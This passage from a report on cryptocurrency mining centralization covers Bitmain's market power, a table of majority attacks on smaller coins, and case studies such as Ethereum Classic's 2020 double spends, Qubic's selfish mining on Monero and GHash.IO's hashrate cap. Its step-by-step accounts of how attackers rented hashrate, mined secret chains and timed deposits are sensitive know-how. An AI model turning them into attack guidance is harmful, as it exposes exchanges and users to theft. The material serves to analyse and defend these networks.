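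Owners can reduce this risk by replacing the maker's firmware. Of the hashrate covered by 31 responses to the Cambridge survey, only 44.4 percent ran on the manufacturer's own firmware. Another 26.4 percent ran on Vnish, an independent product, and 17.6 percent ran on firmware that mining companies had written themselves. If the 44.4 percent share also holds for Bitmain machines, around 36 percent of the surveyed hashrate ran on Bitmain machines with Bitmain firmware. New firmware would not remove a switch built into the chip, but nobody has publicly shown that such a switch exists.

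### Who gets the machines

A maker's power to choose its customers depends on how badly miners want its machines. In late 2021, a petahash per second of mining capacity earned about $400 a day, and Bitmain required customers to pay up front. Axios' *Trump family's $314M bitcoin mining deal underscores new market reality* (2025) quotes Chris Brendler, an analyst who covers mining companies, about these payment terms, which nearly ruined many buyers when the price of bitcoin collapsed.

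By October 2025 the same hashrate earned about $50 a day, and the bargaining positions had reversed. American Bitcoin, a mining company backed by Eric and Donald Trump Jr., got 16,299 machines from Bitmain in return for a pledge of bitcoin worth $314 million within two years. In her letter, Warren presented the deal as a sign of special treatment for the president's family, quoting press reports that called the terms "unusual" and "distinctly generous". Brendler told Axios that such terms were not unusual at all. Hut 8, American Bitcoin's majority owner, said it had negotiated the deal before American Bitcoin existed and before the 2024 election.

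Bitmain's deal with another miner, HIVE, supports Brendler's account of generous terms. TheEnergyMag's *Over 32% of All Bitcoin Now Comes From Public Miners* (2025) reports that HIVE also pledged bitcoin for its machines in the second quarter of 2025, with an option to buy the coins back. The generous terms are therefore documented, but the political motive is not. The two periods also show that a maker with around 80 percent of the market has much less leverage when mining barely pays. Axios compares Bitmain's position to Nvidia's in AI, but notes that newcomers can still make easy money in AI.

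### Inquiries and new makers

American officials worry about Bitmain mostly for reasons unrelated to Bitcoin's ledger. A mining site can hold 10,000 machines that use roughly 3.5 kilowatts each, or about 35 megawatts in total, and anyone who could switch them all on or off at once could disturb a local power grid. The Department of Homeland Security investigated both this risk and espionage in an inquiry called Operation Red Sunset. Bitmain said it knew of no such investigation and called the allegations "unequivocally false", according to The Block's *US probes Chinese bitcoin-mining machine giant Bitmain over national security concerns* (2025).

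The public evidence for remote control is old. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 2342, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) states as fact that Bitmain staff in China can control the machines, but it relies on a 2023 newspaper article about the code found in 2017. The committee also cites widespread customs fraud in the import of Chinese machines, and a presidential order that barred a Chinese-backed company from owning a mining site near a nuclear missile installation in Wyoming. Neither the fraud nor the order, which dealt with the land's ownership and location, is evidence that current machines can be controlled remotely.

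In January 2025, the Commerce Department put Bitmain's affiliate Sophgo on a trade blacklist for helping China develop advanced chips. In March 2026, two senators introduced the Mined in America Act, which would require mining sites that want a government certification to phase out machines from makers tied to foreign adversaries (Office of Senator Bill Cassidy, *Cassidy, Lummis Introduce Bill to Boost U.S. Digital Asset Mining*, 2026). Certification would be voluntary, so the bill's effect would depend on how much miners value certification and whether they can buy good machines elsewhere.

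Some alternatives now exist. Slower progress in chip manufacturing gave newcomers a better chance of catching up. Since 2022, Bitdeer, the American startup Auradine and the payments company Block have entered the market. Bitdeer and Auradine were among five makers whose 2025 machines had similar efficiency. In 2024, Block agreed to supply the mining company Core Scientific with enough 3-nanometer chips to compute about 15 quintillion hashes per second, or 1.6 percent of the network's hashrate in October 2026. Canaan's *The unbundling of the mining rig* says progress since then has been unclear, though Canaan is a competitor. It also describes large miners that now want to buy only the chips and circuit boards and build the rest of the machine themselves. They would still depend on the maker for chips, but could choose all the software that connects to the internet.

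### Designing a puzzle for ordinary computers

Other currencies have tried to avoid specialized chips. Monero changed its hash function several times in 2018 and 2019 to disable ASICs built for the previous version, and in November 2019 it adopted RandomX. For each mining attempt, RandomX uses the block header to generate random programs that the miner has to run. These programs mix several kinds of arithmetic, jump between instructions and read from about two gigabytes of memory. A chip that does all this well needs most of the parts of an ordinary processor, so a specialized design can leave out little. Bitmain has sold a RandomX machine since 2023, but its advantage over a good desktop processor is far smaller than that of a Bitcoin ASIC.

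Intel and AMD make most of the processors that suit RandomX, Monero's mining algorithm, so the supply is still concentrated. But mining is a tiny part of their business, and hundreds of millions of suitable computers are already in use, so no maker could easily keep the best machines from miners.

However, general-purpose processors have other uses, so their owners lose little if Monero collapses. ASIC owners face a much larger stock cost if their coin collapses. General-purpose machines are also easier to gather for a short attack. Expanse, the small currency whose hashrate was easy to rent on NiceHash, was mined on graphics chips, and Qubic's 2025 campaign against Monero used ordinary processors. Criminals can even mine on computers they have broken into, without paying for the hardware or the electricity.

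Specialization also gives the maker a stake in the currency. In 2018, Bitmain got 94.3 percent of its revenue from selling mining machines and held $886.9 million in cryptocurrency, about 28 percent of its assets, so a collapse of Bitcoin would have ruined it. This is a good reason to doubt that Bitmain would choose to attack the currency, but it would not stop a government from ordering a shutdown. It also does not discourage the use of an advantage like covert AsicBoost, which need not lower the coin's price.

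The owners' stake protects only the coin that gives the machines most of their value. Bitcoin's ASICs can also mine smaller currencies that use the same hash function, and an owner could attack one of those and go back to mining Bitcoin the next day. A small currency that shares Bitcoin's hash function therefore depends on Bitcoin's chip makers without getting the protection that specialized chips give Bitcoin.

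## Majority attacks that happened

Nobody has carried out a majority attack on Bitcoin, but attackers have rewritten the ledgers of smaller currencies dozens of times. Finance Magnates' *What is a 51% Attack?* names Krypton and Shift, both attacked in August 2016, as early victims. For some attacks since 2018, there is enough evidence to work out where the attackers got their hashrate, what they stole and how the coin's price changed.

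### The known cases

Moroz and colleagues listed the double-spend attacks known up to February 2020. The table adds Verge, one of five currencies that *Exploring the Attack Surface of Blockchain* (Saad, Spaulding and colleagues, 2019) lists as attacked in May and June 2018. It also adds three attacks on Ethereum Classic later in 2020 and two deep reorganizations from 2025 and 2026. A dash means that the sources give no figure.

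| Currency | Date | Blocks replaced | Double-spent | Source of hashrate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin Gold | May 16–19, 2018 | – | $17.5 million | – |
| Verge | May–June 2018 | – | – | – |
| Zencash | June 2, 2018 | – | $600,000 | – |
| Vertcoin | October 12–18, 2018 | – | $100,000 | – |
| Ethereum Classic | January 5–8, 2019 | – (12 attacks) | $1.1 million | – |
| Litecoin Cash | July 4–7, 2019 | 40–100 (six times) | $50,000 | – |
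| Expanse | July 29, 2019 | – | $10 | – |
| Vertcoin | December 1, 2019 | – | $30 | – |
| Bitcoin Gold | January 23–24, 2020 | about 15 (twice) | $70,000 | – |
| Bitcoin Gold | February 8–11, 2020 | – (eight times) | $120,000 | – |
| Ethereum Classic | July 31–August 1, 2020 | about 3,600 | $5.6 million | Rented on NiceHash |
| Ethereum Classic | August 5–6, 2020 | 4,236 | $1.68 million | Probably rented on NiceHash |
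| Ethereum Classic | August 29, 2020 | over 7,000 | unclear | – |
| Monero | September 14, 2025 | 18 | none reported | Probably Qubic's mining pool |
| Litecoin | April 25, 2026 | 13 | 11,010 litecoins | Miners with outdated software |

The thefts with a dollar figure add up to about $27 million, which is small next to other cryptocurrency crime. Moroz and colleagues cite a Wall Street Journal count of more than $1.5 billion stolen in 56 prominent attacks of other kinds between 2014 and 2018. Unlike a majority attacker, a thief who steals an exchange's keys doesn't need hashrate or a victim willing to trade.

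The amounts lost are also uncertain. Saad and colleagues put the losses from all five attacks in May and June 2018 at $5 million, less than a third of what Moroz and colleagues report for Bitcoin Gold alone.

### Attacks that nobody recorded

A failed double spend usually leaves no public record, because an attacker whose secret chain falls behind has no reason to publish it. So we can't tell from these cases how often attempts fail.

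Successful attacks can go unnoticed too. A node that joins later downloads only the accepted chain, so somebody has to be watching when the blocks change, and few people were watching in 2018. CoinGeek credits Mark Nesbitt, a security engineer at Coinbase, with identifying that year's attack on Vertcoin, and Moroz and colleagues also use Nesbitt as their source on the attacks on Ethereum Classic three months later.

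In July 2019, a tool called the Reorg Tracker began logging reorganizations on 20 currencies. By February 2020 it had detected 18 double-spend attacks on four of them, including the $10 theft from Expanse and the $30 theft from Vertcoin. Moroz and colleagues take such small thefts as a sign that some attacks are cheap. The attackers may also have been testing their software. MIT's Digital Currency Initiative counted more than 40 reorganizations at least six blocks deep in 2019 and 2020, according to The Defiant, so the table is probably missing several attacks from those years.

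Victims have reason to keep quiet, because an exchange that admits a loss may scare off customers and attract more thieves. The victim is unknown in seven of the nine entries on the list by Moroz and colleagues.

### Twelve hours on Ethereum Classic

The attack on Ethereum Classic on July 31, 2020 is the easiest to follow because of a software bug. Open Ethereum, one of several programs that the network's nodes ran, failed to switch to the attacker's chain. Bitquery, a company that analyzes blockchain data, was running Open Ethereum, so it still had the public chain that nodes running other programs had discarded, and could compare the two versions transaction by transaction.

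According to Bitquery's *Attacker Stole 807K ETC in Ethereum Classic 51% Attack*, the attacker withdrew about 807,000 coins from an exchange, probably OKEx, into five wallets between July 29 and 31. At 16:36 UTC on July 31, the attacker began mining blocks in secret. Within about an hour, five transactions in those blocks had moved the coins to other wallets the attacker controlled.

From 18:00 UTC until 02:50 the next morning, the attacker sent the same coins back to the exchange on the public chain, in small amounts and through intermediary wallets. The exchange credited the deposits, which left the attacker hours to sell the coins and withdraw the proceeds. At 04:53 UTC the attacker published the secret chain, and the deposits disappeared. Honest miners lost the rewards for every block they had found in those 12 hours.

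The secret blocks contained only 11 transactions. Bitquery thinks this is why some people first guessed that a miner had lost its internet connection.

The attacker rented the machines on NiceHash, where the price of hashrate for this puzzle reached a record during the attack. Bitquery's *Ethereum Classic 51% Chain Attack July 31, 2020* estimates the bill by assuming that the attacker rented everything on offer, 7 trillion hashes per second, for half a day at 5 bitcoins per trillion per day:

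$$7 \times \tfrac{1}{2} \times 5 = 17.5 \text{ bitcoins}$$

That was about $192,000. The attacker also collected about 13,000 coins in block rewards, worth roughly $90,000, so stealing $5.6 million cost around $100,000 net.

These numbers fit the rental model of Moroz and colleagues surprisingly well. In that model, an attacker who pays double the usual price for hashrate spends twice what it earns in block rewards, which here would be $180,000. At the same prices, the exchange would have had to hold deposits for about four weeks to make the attack unprofitable.

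### Two more attacks in August

Five days later, the same attacker replaced another 15 hours of blocks and double-spent coins left over from the first theft. Bitquery's *Ethereum Classic Attack, 8 August* finds that the secret blocks contained conflicting transactions for 465,444 coins, worth about $3.3 million. Bitquery could trace only about 238,000 of those coins to services that probably lost money, including 143,000 sent to the exchange Bitfinex. Counting from the secret blocks alone would have nearly doubled the estimate of the theft.

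The third attack came on August 29 and replaced about two days of blocks. The Block's *Ethereum Classic was hit with another 51% attack* (2020) cites an estimate from the website Crypto51 that renting enough hashrate to attack the network cost $4,860 an hour. At that price, two days cost about $233,000, before counting the block rewards. Moroz and colleagues call Crypto51 sometimes unreliable, and one reason for caution is that a large renter pushes up the price, as the July attack shows.

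A week before the third attack, ETC Labs, an organization that supports the currency, announced that it would mine defensively to steady the falling hashrate. Its technology coordinator told CoinDesk (2020) that the timing was "very suspicious". ForkLog's *Ethereum Classic hit by another 51% attack* reports that after the attack, the Ethereum Classic team advised exchanges to wait for more than 7,000 confirmations, then raised the number to about 10,000. If 7,000 blocks take two days, 10,000 take almost three, and a currency whose users have to wait that long isn't much use for payments.

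### What the victims had in common

Ethereum Classic used the same mining puzzle as Ethereum, so miners could move their machines between the two. In August 2020, Ethereum Classic's hashrate was about 3 percent of Ethereum's by its own team's estimate and 1 percent by Crypto51's figures. Miners with a small fraction of Ethereum's hashrate could therefore switch to Ethereum Classic and hold a majority there.

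However, a currency with only a small share of the hashrate for its puzzle was not always attacked. Bitcoin Cash uses the same puzzle as Bitcoin but had only about 5 percent of Bitcoin's hashrate in February 2020. Moroz and colleagues calculate that one large Bitcoin pool could have attacked with more than three times the hashrate of the whole Bitcoin Cash network, but they list no double spend against Bitcoin Cash.

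The difference may be how much hashrate an outsider could rent. The table compares the hashrate NiceHash offered with each network's total hashrate, mostly in February 2020. The Bitcoin Cash figure is calculated from the amount for sale and the network's hashrate at the time. The Ethereum Classic figure is Bitquery's rough comparison from July 2020.

| Currency | Hashrate for rent, as a share of the network | Known double spends in 2019–2020 |
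|---|---|---|
| Expanse | about 7,000% | Yes |
| Ethereum Classic | roughly 100% | Yes |
| Bitcoin Cash | about 10% | No |
| Ethereum | 2% | No |
| Bitcoin | 0.5% | No |

Someone who rents mining power can stay anonymous, while the operator of a large Bitcoin pool has a business to protect and members who could leave. That may be why none of these operators took the opportunity to attack.

Five currencies are too few to prove much, and cheap hashrate doesn't guarantee an attack. The Reorg Tracker's operators chose its 20 currencies partly because they looked easy to attack with rented machines, but 16 of them suffered no detected double spend in those seven months. Attackers also need an exchange that lists the coin, holds enough money to be worth robbing and pays out quickly. They have to write their own software too, since ordinary pool software doesn't mine secret chains.

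Attackers seem to have studied how many confirmations their victims required. In January 2020, the exchange Binance required 12 confirmations before customers could withdraw Bitcoin Gold, and the two reorganizations that month were each about 15 blocks deep. Binance then raised its requirement to 20. Bitcoin Gold had already switched to a new hash function after the thefts of 2018, but the later attackers still found enough hashrate.

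### How prices reacted

In the economic models, a fall in the coin's price deters attackers, but prices did not always fall after real attacks. In the three cases that Moroz and colleagues compared, Bitcoin Gold fell after the attacks of May 2018 but rose after those of January 2020, and Litecoin Cash held roughly steady in July 2019. Ethereum Classic dropped by more than 7.5 percent after the attacks of January 2019, according to *The Hidden Plumbing of Stablecoins* (2026). After the second attack of August 2020, CoinDesk reported that the coin was down less than 1 percent over 24 hours.

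A software failure can do more damage than a majority attack. *The Hidden Plumbing of Stablecoins* also reports that Ethereum's price fell about 30 percent within hours of a 2016 theft from The DAO, an investment fund whose code had a bug.

A coin's price change after an attack reflects both the attack and that week's market movements. *Blockchain Nash Dynamics and the Pursuit of Compliance* (2022) tries to separate the two by comparing the coin's price five days after an attack with the price it would have had if it had moved in line with Bitcoin. Five days is a guess at when the attacker could sell its block rewards. This comparison is better than the raw price change, but small coins often move independently of Bitcoin, so a difference of a few percent could still be chance.

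The timing of the sale also weakens the deterrent. The Ethereum Classic attacker could sell the deposited coins before revealing the secret chain, at a price that didn't yet reflect the attack. Only the recovered coins and the block rewards could lose value afterward. A 10 percent price drop would have cost the attacker about $570,000, or a tenth of the theft.

### Counterattacks on Bitcoin Gold

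Bitcoin Gold had eight reorganizations in February 2020, and Moroz and colleagues found signs that four of them were counterattacks. The eight fall into three separate contests. Two consisted of an attack followed by one counterattack, and the third had four reorganizations.

The three contests only partly fit the war-of-attrition model, in which the victim can outlast the attacker. If the two sides took turns, the defender made the last move each time, which is consistent with the model. But an attacker in the model would foresee this and never attack, and here somebody attacked three times in four days. Perhaps the attacker didn't know that the victim was ready, or still didn't believe it after the first contest.

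The evidence is thin, and Moroz and colleagues call it preliminary. Nobody has identified the participants, so the same person could have been on both sides, testing the software for a larger theft. The contests also involved only $120,000 in total, so they are weak evidence of what an exchange would do to recover millions.

### Litecoin's fork without a majority attacker

In April 2026, an attacker double-spent coins on Litecoin, a much larger currency, without a majority of the hashrate. *Litecoin MWEB Security Incident Postmortem*, the developers' account, traces the problem to a bug in Litecoin's privacy feature. The bug let a miner create coins from nothing, and somebody had already used it in March to create about 85,000 litecoins. The developers privately gave the large mining pools corrected software.

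When an attacker tried the same trick on April 25, the upgraded nodes rejected the bad block as intended, but the block also triggered a second bug that stopped many of them from mining. Miners who hadn't upgraded accepted the block and kept building on it, so the invalid chain was longer for a while. After 13 blocks, the upgraded pools coordinated, got their machines working again and overtook the invalid chain.

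The Block's *Litecoin rewrites three hours of history* (2026) reports that attackers used the fork to attempt double spends against services that swap cryptocurrencies. One such service, NEAR Intents, paid out 7.79 bitcoins for 11,000 litecoins that no longer existed once the valid chain replaced the fork.

A minority of the hashrate became a majority of the hashrate still running, as in a remote shutdown of mining machines. The attacker didn't need to own or rent that minority, because it came from honest miners running outdated software.

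### Qubic's campaign against Monero

Qubic is a blockchain network that directs its members' computers to outside tasks, which in 2025 included mining Monero. According to Lee and Kim, Qubic reported selling the Monero to buy back and destroy some of its own tokens and to pay its miners bonuses. Newman had described how an attacker could recruit miners through a pool that offered better terms, and Qubic did so in public. In August 2025 it announced a "51% takeover" of Monero and presented the campaign as a demonstration of selfish mining.

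Checking the claim was difficult because Monero hides who receives a block's reward. Each reward goes to a new one-time address, and blocks carry no pool labels. Lee and Kim began with orphan blocks that they could attribute to Qubic and noticed a pattern in a spare field of each block's first transaction. They searched for this pattern and found 13,000 blocks.

They then compared these with a list from two Monero volunteers, Sergei Chernykh and a developer known as DataHoarder, who had been recording the traffic on Qubic's network. The volunteers' list contained 12,989 of the 13,000 blocks and another 782 that the search had missed. For a final check, they used Qubic's view keys, which reveal the rewards paid to a given address. Qubic published these keys after each week of mining.

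Lee and Kim attributed 13,782 of 58,944 blocks, an average share of 23.38 percent, to Qubic over about eleven weeks from August to mid-October.

### Hours above half, but no days

Qubic's share of blocks approached or exceeded 50 percent in several individual hours, but it never reached 51 percent over a whole day or week.

Finding more than half the blocks in a single hour is weak evidence that a pool has a majority of the hashrate. Monero produces about 30 blocks an hour, and a pool with 35 percent of the hashrate will find more than half of them by luck in about 3 percent of hours, or roughly once every day and a half. Over a day of 720 blocks, luck typically shifts such a pool's share by only about 2 percentage points, so the daily figures are a much better test.

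Qubic still disrupted Monero. When it was most active, orphan branches longer than one block became common, while at other times almost every branch was one block long. The deepest known reorganization came on September 14, when a hidden chain replaced 18 blocks and invalidated 117 transactions, according to ForkLog's *Monero Experiences Largest Block Reorganisation in 12 Years*. The Defiant describes a milder effect, in which the transactions went back into the queue and the payments were delayed.

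Crypto News Australia's *Monero Jumps 7% Despite 18-Block Reorg and Security Concerns* notes that most people blamed Qubic for the reorganization, but nobody had fully confirmed that Qubic was responsible. The reorganization lasted about 43 minutes and went deeper than the 10 confirmations that Monero users normally wait for.

Replacing 18 blocks doesn't prove that a pool had a majority either. By Rosenfeld's formula, an attacker who has 35 percent of the hashrate and never gives up has about a 7 percent chance of replacing 18 blocks in a given attempt. With 28 percent, the chance is below 1 percent, but a pool that withholds blocks for weeks makes many attempts.

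### Less income than honest mining

Lee and Kim identified ten periods, lasting from several hours to many days, in which frequent orphan blocks indicate that Qubic was probably withholding blocks. Qubic's share of the hashrate averaged 28.33 percent in these periods.

When one of Qubic's blocks tied with a competing block, honest miners almost never built on Qubic's, because its blocks tended to reach other nodes later. In the standard model, a selfish miner who never wins over honest miners in a tie needs more than one third of the hash rate to profit. With 28.33 percent, Qubic would get only 24.56 percent of accepted blocks and lose money.

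Qubic got 25.75 percent, slightly more than the model predicts but less than it would have earned by mining honestly. In some early periods it mostly released its blocks when it was one block ahead, as in Eyal and Sirer's strategy. Later it often released them while it was still two ahead, which earns less in theory but avoids risky ties. Lee and Kim calculated that a pool using this kind of more cautious strategy would get 23.71 percent.

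Selfish mining works only if the pool loses a smaller fraction of its blocks than everyone else does. By Lee and Kim's counts, about 25 percent of Qubic's blocks became orphans in the ten periods, compared with about 15 percent of other miners' blocks. Qubic caused some of this loss itself by mining two competing blocks on top of the same parent at eleven points in the chain, so that at least one of the two was bound to be lost. Most of these cases occurred within four days in August, and Lee and Kim suspect that the pool was failing to coordinate its members' work.

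A selfish miner can also profit after the difficulty falls. Monero adjusts its difficulty continuously, while Bitcoin does so every two weeks, so a Monero miner can withhold blocks for a while and then mine honestly at the lower difficulty.

Lee and Kim estimated this effect by recalculating what the difficulty would have been without the lost blocks. The easier puzzle gave Qubic about 462 extra blocks in the intervals between its active periods. Even so, it earned 49 fewer blocks in those intervals than it would have by mining honestly, and 411 fewer in the active periods. Altogether it got 11,045 blocks instead of an expected 11,505, or 4.0 percent fewer.

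This result depends on knowing how many blocks other miners lost, and no one has a complete record of orphans. The volunteers had seen 93 of Qubic's orphans that never reached Lee and Kim's nodes, and nobody watched the other pools as closely. If other miners' orphans are missing from the data, Qubic's true share of the hashrate was lower and its shortfall smaller. But the shortfall would disappear only if Lee and Kim had missed roughly 2,000 such orphans, more than the 1,800 or so they found.

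The shortfall also cost Qubic little. A Monero block pays about 0.6 coins, so at a price of around $290, the 460 blocks Qubic gave up were worth about $80,000. That is a small sum for eleven weeks of disruption and publicity, though it excludes the bonuses Qubic paid its miners.

### Volunteers try to expose the secret chain

Bahack doubted that an open pool could keep its blocks secret, and Monero's volunteers tested this on Qubic. They connected to Qubic's network from several places and recorded the jobs it sent out and the solutions that came back. They could often match the two to reconstruct a block that Qubic was still withholding, and they then sent it to Monero's nodes before Qubic had planned to release it.

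Qubic responded by encrypting the solutions. Its first method was so simple that the volunteers recovered the key, so it changed the method several times, replaced its keys regularly and rerouted its messages. Finally, it stopped including the full list of transactions in the templates it sent to its members. Members can mine without that list, but an observer needs it to rebuild a valid block. From then on, the volunteers could reconstruct blocks only after Qubic had published them.

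Bahack was therefore right that an open pool leaks information, but a determined operator can stop that information from being useful. The secrecy also left Qubic reliant on a few dispatching points and made its network more centralized.

Lee and Kim could not determine whether the volunteers' efforts changed which blocks Monero accepted or how much Qubic earned. Monero's software had no way to coordinate such a response, so each node treated the exposed blocks like any others. The volunteers' efforts also make Qubic's intentions harder to infer, since Qubic could have released blocks early as part of its strategy or because it was being watched.

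### What the claim of 51 percent achieved

Several news outlets repeated Qubic's claim to a majority, and some still do. The Defiant later wrote in an explainer on majority attacks that the pool "grabbed more than half the hash power". The exchange Kraken paused Monero deposits in August 2025, saying that a single pool had gained more than 50 percent of the hashrate.

Kraken's decision made sense even if Qubic's claim to a majority was wrong. An exchange that credits deposits has to act within hours, while the measurements showing that Qubic had no lasting majority took months. Even a pool with a third of the hashrate could sometimes have reversed payments that had ten confirmations. For people who wanted to deposit Monero at Kraken, though, the effect was the same as if Qubic had held a majority.

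Monero's price rose by more than 7 percent in the hours after the 18-block reorganization. Between August 1 and October 17, it ranged from about $236 to $343 and ended only 1.0 percent lower. Qubic's own token fell 43.2 percent over the same period.

Lee and Kim consider whether the campaign was a sabotage attack. A bet against Monero held over the whole period would have earned almost nothing, though one closed at the right moment could have made a profit. Publicity is a more plausible motive, given how Qubic promoted the campaign. The fall in the price of Qubic's token doesn't rule out this motive, because nobody knows how the token would have performed without the publicity.

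## Majorities that were not used, and the checks that held

GHash.IO, the pool that passed half of Bitcoin's hashrate in June 2014, never attacked Bitcoin, and a month later its share had fallen to a third. Its restraint has several possible explanations, including that members could leave the pool and that its owner had a business to protect. In later disputes over Bitcoin and Bitcoin Cash, miners, users and companies wanted different things, so it is easier to see which groups could stop the others.

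### GHash.IO approaches one half

GHash.IO belonged to CEX.IO, a London exchange that also sold customers small shares of mining capacity. The pool already had a poor reputation. In 2013 somebody had used it to cheat BetCoin Dice, a gambling site that accepted bets before the payments were confirmed. Blocks from the pool contained transactions that conflicted with the bets, so the site never got the money. This kind of theft doesn't require a majority of the mining power, because an unconfirmed payment isn't in any block yet. CoinDesk's *Bitcoin Miners Ditch Ghash.io Pool Over Fears of 51% Attack* reports that CEX.IO condemned the attack, denied any connection with it and said it had rewritten the pool's software after taking control of the platform.

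In January 2014 the pool's share rose from 32 to 42 percent within 24 hours, according to SiliconANGLE (2014), and Bitcoin forums filled with appeals to leave it. CEX.IO temporarily stopped accepting new independent mining facilities and promised a feature to let its own customers mine through other pools. Many miners left, and CoinDesk (2014) reports that the share began to fall within a day.

GHash.IO's share of mining rose again. On June 13, Hacking Distributed's *In Ghash Bitcoin Trusts* (2014) announced that the pool had reached 51 percent and that Bitcoin was no longer decentralized. If that figure came from a single day's blocks, it was uncertain, because a pool with 47 percent of the machines could easily find 51 percent of a day's blocks by luck.

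The same day, the mining company BitFury withdrew a petahash per second from the pool, CoinDesk reported. Bitcoin's difficulty at the time implies a network of roughly 96 petahashes per second, so the withdrawal reduced the pool's share by about one percentage point. The price of bitcoin fell by as much as 11 percent in 12 hours and later recovered, and nobody observed suspicious activity on the network (Pick, 2014, *GHash commits to 39.99% hashrate cap at mining summit*).

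CEX.IO first commented on June 16, according to CoinDesk's *Ghash.io*. It said it would never launch a 51 percent attack, but it was reluctant to shrink. According to Pick, the company was defiant at this stage and argued that Bitcoin needed a permanent solution, not workarounds that slowed down a popular pool.

### The pledge of 39.99 percent

On July 9, CEX.IO hosted a meeting in London. Its summary, *51% Discussion* (2014), lists chip makers, investors, Bitcoin developers and the computer scientist Emin Gün Sirer among the participants, but nobody from established rival pools such as BTC Guild. The participants agreed that no existing technical fix could be put in place immediately. GHash.IO said it was not aiming to exceed 39.99 percent of the hashrate, and that if it came close, it would ask miners to move their machines elsewhere. It also promised a committee to raise money for a lasting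 solution.

The pledge had no enforcement mechanism. SiliconANGLE's *Did GHash.io deliver another empty promise?* (2014) reports that the pool had already promised to stay below 40 percent and broken that promise in June. BTC Guild's plan for the same situation, raising its fees and closing registration, did not depend on members' goodwill. CoinDesk's *GHash Commits to 40% Hashrate Cap at Bitcoin Mining Summit* reports that Peter Todd, who attended the London meeting, doubted that GHash.IO's leaders understood how serious the problem was.

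On the developers' mailing list, Carvalho recalled that Nakamoto had once proposed a "gentleman's agreement" to postpone mining on graphics chips for as long as possible. By October 2010 miners were using these chips anyway.

Friedenbach objected to the level of the pledged cap because a pool with 40 percent of the hash rate still has an even chance of reversing a payment with six confirmations. Keeping that risk below 1 percent would have required a cap of about 16 percent. The pledged cap was set a margin below the share at which an attack becomes certain, and wasn't based on the risk to people receiving payments.

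### Exit, reputation or stake

By July 17, GHash.IO's share had fallen from 51 to 33 percent. Bitcoin's difficulty rose quickly that summer, and the network's hashrate grew by roughly a third between mid-June and mid-July, so the pool's own hashrate needed to shrink by only about 15 percent. If the network had stayed the same size, about a third of the pool's machines would have had to leave. Most of the fall in its share came from new machines that started mining elsewhere.

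Exit mattered, but mainly because miners chose not to join the pool. Not joining is easier than leaving, and in 2014 it reduced the pool's share quickly because the network was growing so fast. In a network that isn't growing, members would have to move a third of the pool's machines to cause the same fall.

Reputation seems to have driven both the departures and the pledge. The pool's members lost no money in June, so those who left most likely did so because of the publicity. But reputation didn't keep the pool small beforehand, since its share was larger in June than it had been during the uproar in January.

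CEX.IO's chief information officer, Jeffrey Smith, said the company had invested too much time, money and computing power in Bitcoin to put it in jeopardy. In a 2014 post for Princeton's CITP, Felten called this the "golden goose" argument. Each block paid about $15,000 at the time, so half of all blocks brought in roughly $1.1 million a day. An attack that destroyed confidence in Bitcoin would end that income.

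But most of that money belonged to the pool's members, so the operator's share of the loss was much smaller. CEX.IO had more at stake than that share, because its exchange and mining contracts also depended on demand for bitcoins. The 11 percent fall in price shows that the market reacted to the mere possibility of an attack, but a temporary fall doesn't cost a long-term owner much.

A stake also restrains only the person who has it. One Reddit user quoted by SiliconANGLE thought the pool's good intentions didn't matter, because armed people, possibly in uniform, could shut it down or take it over.

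GHash.IO never regained its position, and its final decline was mostly a business failure. CEX.IO suspended its mining contracts in January 2015, after the falling price of bitcoin had made them unprofitable, and the pool closed in 2016.

### Two pools rewrite Bitcoin Cash

In May 2019, two Bitcoin Cash mining pools did use their combined hashrate against another miner. Bitcoin Cash had split from Bitcoin in 2017 and had never adopted SegWit, but some users had sent coins to SegWit addresses by mistake and could not spend them. An upgrade on May 15 made those coins spendable again, but it also let miners take coins that weren't theirs.

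An unknown miner tried to take coins worth over $1 million that were intended for others. The pools BTC.top and BTC.com built a competing branch that left out this miner's transactions and overtook the two blocks on the other branch. On the new branch, the coins went to addresses that apparently belonged to the intended recipients.

The two pools together had about half of Bitcoin Cash's hashrate. They may not have had a majority, since a large minority can replace two blocks with a little luck. Their actions still fit the definition of a majority attack, because they discarded valid blocks to exclude transactions they disapproved of.

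Many Bitcoin Cash users approved because they believed the pools had stopped a thief. Critics replied that the unknown miner had followed the software's rules, and that two companies had decided which valid payments would count.

None of the checks that seemed to work on GHash.IO could have prevented this. Members had no reason to leave the pools, whose reputations probably improved among Bitcoin Cash users, and returning lost coins did not lower the currency's value. A stake in the coin discourages miners from using a majority in ways that people will hate. It does much less to stop them from censoring an unpopular target, and the next target may have a better claim to the money.

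### Miners and companies against users in 2017

The dispute over the SegWit upgrade tested whether a majority of miners could change Bitcoin's rules. SegWit tightened the rules, so miners could enforce it on their own, but it would activate only if 95 percent of blocks in a two-week period signaled support. In early 2017, only about a third did.

Two groups tried to break the deadlock. Some users installed software, known as BIP-148, that from August 1 would reject every block without the SegWit signal. In May, more than 50 companies, together with miners who had over 80 percent of the hashrate, signed the New York Agreement. They agreed to activate SegWit first, then double the basic block size limit within six months. The second step became known as SegWit2x.

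In July the miners adopted a rule that let 80 percent of the hashrate force the signal. SegWit locked in soon afterward, and the users' deadline passed without consequence. People still disagree about who forced whom. Supporters of user activism credit the deadline, but Lopp, in *BIP-110 Post Mortem*, points out that the miners' own rule kept the BIP-148 rejection rule from ever triggering. The deadline may have hurried the miners, but it didn't test whether the users' chain could have survived.

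SegWit2x was a better test. Its larger blocks would have broken the existing rules, so every node that hadn't installed new software would have rejected them. Bitcoin's main developers refused to support the change, and many users objected. Exchanges began offering futures on the two possible coins. In Lopp's view these markets showed real economic interest in larger blocks, but traders valued the SegWit2x coin at only a small fraction of the original coin's price.

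On November 8, about a week before the change was due, its organizers called it off, saying they had not built enough consensus. Most blocks still carried a label supporting the agreement. A majority of miners had tightened the rules in July but failed to loosen them in November, as we would expect from the distinction between Felten's two examples.

Bitcoin Cash was another attempt to get larger blocks, and its backers went ahead without agreement. Lopp notes that they included the investor Roger Ver and Bitmain's co-founder Jihan Wu, and that even they could not persuade exchanges and users to treat their chain as Bitcoin. They were free to split off, but most of the value stayed with Bitcoin.

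### Foundry asks its miners

In 2026 a group of node operators tried to impose a rule that almost no miner wanted. The proposal, BIP-110, would have limited non-payment data in transactions for about a year. The rule would activate early if 55 percent of blocks signaled support. Otherwise, from block 961,632 onward, nodes running the BIP-110 software would reject every block that did not signal support.

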